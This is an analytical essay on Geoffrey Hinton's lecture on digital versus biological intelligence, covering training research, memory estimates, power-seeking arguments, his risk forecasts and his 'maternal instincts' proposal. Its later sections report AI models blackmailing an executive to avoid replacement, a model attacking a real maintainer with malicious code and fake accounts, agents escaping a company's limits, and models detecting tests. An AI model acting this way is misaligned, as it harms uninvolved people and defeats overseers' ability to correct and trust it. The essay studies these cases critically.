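Engineers have made more definite progress with evolution strategies, a form of perturbation learning that adds different random noise to each of many copies of a network, then moves the shared weights towards the copies that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to use this method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of weights. Most researchers had assumed the method could not work at that size.

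The amount of computation was an obstacle, as well as the noise. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs needs a million random numbers for every copy. EGGROLL, a method from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), needs only 2,000. It draws 1,000 for the inputs and 1,000 for the outputs, then multiplies every pair to produce the million values. According to the formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), this increases the variance of the estimate of each weight change by only about 0.4 per cent for a layer of this size.

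With the same hardware and time, EGGROLL trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to 35 per cent accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle, while a standard method that uses backpropagation reached 23 per cent. It also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 13 to 30 per cent on a 2024 American mathematics competition, and from 7 to 33 per cent on the 2025 competition. The later paper's method outperformed EGGROLL in most of fourteen settings, again with models of up to 14 billion weights.

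All of these models had already learned language by backpropagation. Fine-tuning is probably much easier for evolution strategies because a trained model already has most of the abilities it needs. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a tiny language model from scratch, with six layers of 256 units, which predicted text one character at a time. With more than a million noisy copies per step, it encoded new text at 3.40 bits per character, slightly better than the 3.58 of a comparison network trained by backpropagation. Its training used about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the comparison network had a different design and used a plain form of backpropagation. Evolution strategies may therefore be useful where text is scarce and computing power is plentiful, but nobody has used them to train a large language model from scratch.

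These results don't help analog hardware much either. EGGROLL's machines reduce communication by sending each other only the scores. Every machine then regenerates all the noise from known starting numbers and applies the same update. This requires identical weights and identical arithmetic, which is the digital property in premise 1. It also shows how little copies may need to exchange to learn together. A million copies can share a million scores, far fewer than the trillion numbers in a full weight update.

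Training on analog devices themselves has reached a much smaller scale. In *Backpropagation-free training of deep physical neural networks* (2023), Ali Momeni and colleagues trained networks that computed with sound, light and microwaves, and their method did not need a detailed model of the physics. Hinton had asked for just such a method, but they tested it on recognising vowels and simple images. Zhiwei Xue and colleagues reported optical networks with millions of weights in *Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks* (2024). Hinton's trillion-weight mortal computer would be hundreds of thousands of times larger.

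### How much a model knows

One rough check on Hinton's thousandfold figure is to compare how many bits a model and a person might store.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them, and the experimenters know exactly how much information they hold. They gave each model more and more strings until the amount it stored stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits. On average, the models stored roughly 3.6 bits per weight, and doubling the numerical precision of the weights barely changed this.

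The usual estimate of how much people remember comes from a 1986 paper by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, which *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) summarises. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took sensitive tests minutes or days later. He compared their scores with those of people who had not seen the material to work out how much they had retained. Whatever the material, people retained about two bits per second of study, which comes to somewhat more than a billion bits over a lifetime.

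A model with a trillion weights, Hinton's guess for GPT-4, would hold 3.6 trillion bits at Morris's rate. That is 3,600 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits for a person. Counting two bits for every waking second of 70 years raises the estimate for a person to about three billion bits, and the model would then hold about 1,200 times as much. Hinton's figure of a thousand times is reasonable by this calculation, though perhaps by luck.

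The inputs are rough. Morris's rate comes from models more than 100,000 times smaller than GPT-4 supposedly was. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts factual storage at 2 to 4 bits per weight, but a similar test on random data in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8, which would lower the multiple from 3,600 to 800. Merkle considered Landauer's figure accurate only to within a factor of ten or so, and the figure leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

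A worse problem is that the calculation compares what a model could hold with what a person has taken in. At two bits for each of its 100 trillion connections, the brain could hold 200 trillion bits, about 55 times as much as the model. Merkle distrusted such estimates because the brain is highly redundant and many connections may add nothing to memory. Still, Landauer's figure shows that people take in information slowly, and is little evidence of how much a brain could store.

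Stored bits are also a poor measure of knowledge, because someone who understands addition doesn't need to memorise sums. Morris and colleagues used random strings to exclude the learning of general rules, and found that models trained on real text begin to replace memorised details with general patterns once their capacity fills up. The calculation makes it plausible that GPT-4 held far more facts than any person, but doesn't show which of them understood more.

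Children learn far more from each example than large language models do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) notes that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, whereas large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. In the challenge, which first ran in 2023, research teams train the best model they can on 10 million or 100 million words. On the organisers' tests, mostly of grammar and language understanding, the winning design of the first round beat some models trained on trillions of words. In the second round, in 2024, entries that used more computation on the same text tended to score higher. Making the text more child-like seems to help less. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study in which training on speech addressed to children gave no consistent gain in grammar in English, French or German.

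So language models can learn grammar from much less text than large models use, but they don't learn about the world from so little. Children have help that these models lack, including sight, touch, adults who answer them and whatever brain structure they inherit.

These figures also indicate how much Huszár's objection matters. If a model needs 10,000 times as many words as a child, 10,000 copies reading at the speed of speech would together learn a language about as fast as one child. In practice, each copy reads far faster than anyone talks, and companies can run many copies for months. Digital models can therefore learn more than people even though they learn much less from each sentence. Their disadvantage is greatest when there are few examples, as with a new card rule, or when each example takes time and money to collect.

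### How the premises have fared

The evidence has strengthened premise 4, on sharing, more than any other premise. Copies of a model can pool their weight changes even after training separately and on different chips. In practice, sharing is still limited after deployment, because most models don't update their weights while they are being used.

Premise 3, that passing on knowledge by imitating outputs is slow, now matters less than Hinton supposed. *Learning on the Job* gave each of two different models the other's written memories, which helped on tasks that neither model could solve unaided. Text carries far fewer bits than a weight update, but a good note can save much trial and error. Analog machines could exchange notes too.

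Premise 5 is weaker than it was in 2023, at least for fine-tuning. It still holds for training large language models from scratch, and no analog device has come close to that scale. The least supported part of the case is still the unstated assumption that the brain lacks a learning procedure good enough to make up for its inability to copy weights. Children's ability to learn from little data counts against this assumption, though nobody yet knows how much of that ability is innate and how much comes from the learning procedure.

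## The lecture's warning about AI and how Hinton has revised it

In Cambridge, Hinton used subgoals to explain why machines that learn far better than people might be dangerous, which doesn't follow from their learning ability alone. Subgoals are intermediate aims that a system adopts because they help with its main goal. Someone who wants to get to Europe, for example, first has to get to an airport. Hinton expected people to let AI systems choose their own subgoals, because an assistant that needs instructions for every step isn't much use. He thought a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at almost everything, would then probably try to gain control, since control helps with almost any goal.

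He had made the same argument earlier that month. Taylor (2023) reported a BBC interview of 2 May in which he described a "nightmare scenario" of chatbots that begin to seek power. At EmTech a day later, in the talk that Coconote transcribed, he explained that a chatbot unable to act physically could still be dangerous, because it would have learned from human writing how people manipulate each other and could get them to act for it. He compared humans to a two-year-old whose parents ask whether it wants peas or cauliflower, and who doesn't realise that it could refuse both.

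Hinton asked the companies to put about as much effort into safety as into making their systems more capable. He didn't ask them to stop. At EmTech he had said that stopping might be sensible but that expecting it was naive. He also admitted that he had no solution, saying that climate change has an obvious remedy in burning less carbon but that he knew of nothing similar for AI. One small comfort he mentioned in Cambridge was that engineers can freeze a model's weights while they look for biases and try to correct them.

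### Why a system might seek control

The lecture's technical premises are about how well machines learn. They don't imply that a machine would want control, so that claim needs a separate argument. Chess programs, for example, play far better than any person but make no effort to stay switched on.

Suppose a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and reach any of three others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four, staying on is the better choice three times out of four. If staying on leaves 99 outcomes within reach, it is better 99 times out of 100. This holds even if the system doesn't value staying on for its own sake. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

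Their proofs cover perfect planners and count across a wide range of possible goals, but no real system plans perfectly and developers don't pick goals at random. The mathematics explains why control is so often useful. Whether a particular system will seek it depends on how people train it and what else it is trying to do.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was once his postdoctoral researcher, thinks Hinton is wrong about this. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, and that humans have that drive because they evolved as a social species in which rank mattered. LeCun often gives the example of orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and have little interest in ruling one another.

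This rebuts the idea that intelligence brings ambition with it, but Hinton's argument doesn't depend on ambition, because the system seeks control only as a means to other goals. LeCun's answer to that version is that engineers can build limits into a system's objectives so that it never considers harmful means. In a June 2025 interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton summed up LeCun's view as the belief that people will always be in control because they build these systems and can make them obedient. Hinton found both this view and its opposite, that AI is certain to kill everyone, too extreme.

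Hinton and LeCun disagree mainly about whether built-in limits will hold. By July 2025 Hinton thought there was evidence that they didn't. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he answered LeCun by pointing out that language models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). A model working as an email assistant at an invented company learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and several rival companies' models did so in about 80 per cent or more, all without being told to. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals, so the experiment shows that models can choose blackmail but gives little indication of how often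 they would in ordinary use.

A more recent case, in July 2026, involved real people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model didn't attack less after being told that its target was a real, uninvolved person. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

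This fits Hinton's argument better than the blackmail does, because deceiving the maintainer was a useful step in a task. It is also a problem for LeCun's position, since the model could recognise the harm and went ahead anyway. But the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and the model was seeking access to one project, not power in general. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it hard to know how they would behave if they didn't suspect a test.

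### How soon, and how likely

Huszár wrote in his blog post that Hinton expected superintelligence in 5 to 20 years. Hinton had posted the same range on Twitter at the start of the month, "without much confidence". Before 2023 he had thought it was 30 to 50 years or more away. His later estimates are hard to compare because he wasn't always estimating the same thing.

| Date | What Hinton was estimating | Estimate |
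|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Time until AI is more intelligent than people | 5 to 20 years |
| May 2024 | Chance of having to confront an AI takeover attempt within 5 to 20 years | About 50% |
| June 2025 | Chance that AI displaces and wipes out humans | 10% to 20% |
| July 2025 | Chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years | 20% |
| August 2025 | Time until AI matches or exceeds people generally | 5 to 20 years |
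| October 2026 | Chance that AI "will destroy us" | 1% |

The June 2025 figure is from Fortune (2025) and the July one from Digital Watch. The last, 1 per cent, is from the headline of El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026), an article in which he also says that he is not a doomer. It is safer to treat the 1 per cent as an outlier than as a change of mind, because a week earlier he had been defending his concern about a 10 per cent risk, and a month later he told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity.

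Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years meant 2028 to 2043 when counted from 2023, and 2030 to 2045 when counted from August 2025. He kept the same range even though he had said in April that AI was developing faster than he expected, as Nolan (2025) reported in *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*.

By late 2026 the early end of the 2023 range looked much more likely than the late end. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. If the trend continued, models would reach tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, in autumn 2028. However, these are largely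 software tasks, and a 50 per cent success rate is low for important work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be slightly earlier than Hinton's range.

The estimates of risk are much less well supported. Hinton told his June 2025 interviewer that 10 to 20 per cent was just his gut feeling. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked the figure as "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*).

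Huang has a point about precision, and Hinton has made at least one famously bad forecast. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ them. The reply about the bus is still good, because a rough estimate can justify precautions if the possible loss is large enough. Even the 1 per cent in *El País* would be a far higher risk than airlines accept.

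### Later versions of the lecture

Five days after the Cambridge lecture, Hinton signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety that called for making reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no argument, but its other signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

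His July keynote to the Association for Computational Linguistics was more about language. In the abstract, Hinton promised to cover forty years of neural language models, especially the question of whether they understand what they are saying, and to speculate about how a brain might implement something like a transformer, the design behind current language models. Understanding matters to the warning because a system that strings words together without understanding them would plan poorly, and there would be less reason to fear its subgoals.

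In Toronto in October 2023, Hinton changed the title to a question, "Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence?" According to the recording's chapter list, he spent about thirty minutes on understanding and the first neural language model, then seven and a half on whether people could control a superintelligence. He had also become more specific about what companies should do. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published that same week, he and other researchers asked companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

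Hinton kept the new title for the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* in February 2024. The Financial Times summarised his answer to the title's question as "almost certainly, yes". He didn't welcome this, and he rejected the argument, made by some people in the technology industry, that preferring humans to electronic minds is a kind of racism.

In his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol in June 2025, Hinton returned to a tiny language model he had built in 1985. It learned facts about two family trees, such as who was whose father, by predicting the last word of each fact. In the process it learned features of each person, such as their generation, that nobody had given it. Hinton thinks the model showed how two theories of meaning fit together, one that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and the other that it is a bundle of features.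 The lecture's abstract also criticizes the motive for building AI more sharply, calling it "incredibly risky" to build digital beings for short-term profit.

The following month in Shanghai, he argued that governments will not cooperate on cyberattacks or weapons, but that none of them wants AI to take over, so they could share methods of making AI benevolent while keeping secret how they make it intelligent. He compared current AI to a tiger cub, which makes a good pet only if the owner can be sure it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up.

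In January 2026, Hinton lectured at Queen's University in Ontario. His tone was darker by then. That month he told BBC *Newsnight* that he was "very sad" about what AI had become and that people weren't taking the dangers seriously enough, according to TeamDay's summary of the interview.

### Maternal instincts

Hinton's tiger cub analogy does not explain how anyone could make sure of what an AI will want. He offered an answer in August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas. He said the only case he knew of in which a more intelligent being lets a less intelligent one control it was a mother with her baby. He concluded that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts.

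The proposal follows from Hinton's argument about control. If a superintelligent system can persuade people to lift any restriction, developers shouldn't rely on restrictions and should work on what the system wants. One worry is that the system might rewrite its own code to remove the maternal instinct. Hinton replied, as Fortune reported, that most such AI mothers wouldn't want to, "because they don't want us to die". This applies the subgoal argument in a way that could protect people. An agent that cares about something has a reason to keep caring, because losing the concern would make it worse at protecting what it cares about. The reply only works if developers get the instinct right the first time, since a system would have the same reason to protect a faulty one.

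Nobody knows how to make an AI motherly, as Hinton acknowledged. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, aided by hormones and the long dependence of young on their mothers. The way language models respond to people comes largely from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. A model trained this way to be motherly might only learn to sound motherly. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Hinton gave the reason himself in November 2026, when he said that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended. This seems the most serious objection to his proposal as it stands.

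Others object to the goal itself. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University who spoke at the same conference, said that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Mothers constantly overrule their babies, so an AI with maternal instincts might not preserve that agency. LeCun was more favorable, calling the idea a simplified version of what he had been proposing for years, with obedience and empathy among the built-in objectives. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026), from Taiwan, describes a dispute among cognitive scientists about the proposal and about whether AI is a new kind of being or just a tool for prediction, which could not have instincts.

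Hinton has stuck with the idea. An October agency report from Spain, ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), contrasts an AI that cares for people as a mother does with one that is merely an obedient assistant.

### Autumn 2026

Hinton told the *Guardian* on 13 October that people were creating "alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. That day, he, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures. Constantin notes that the *Guardian* presented Hinton's remarks alongside a recent case in which AI agents escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

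A month later he appeared in Toronto with Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Field quotes Christiano as seeing a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. A headline in the Danish newspaper B.T. has Hinton warning, ahead of an informal European Council meeting on AI, that AI will kill us in three years (Sanganee, 2026, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*). That is much more definite than anything he said in his other interviews that autumn.

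Hinton now wants development to slow down. In May 2023 he thought it was naive to expect a halt, but in October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe and the public strongly supports it. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, reports that he was glad Anthropic was warning people about AI but doubted its argument for continuing development in case China gets there first. He also thought that AI was close to being able to develop its own successors without human help.

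Hinton is more hopeful than he was in 2023 in one respect, because he had no solution to suggest then and now has a direction for research. He told Kennedy that there were still many things people could do. He is less hopeful that they will do them in time, because he thinks far too little effort is going into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI. That same month he also said of AI, "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it," which TechRadar used as a headline.
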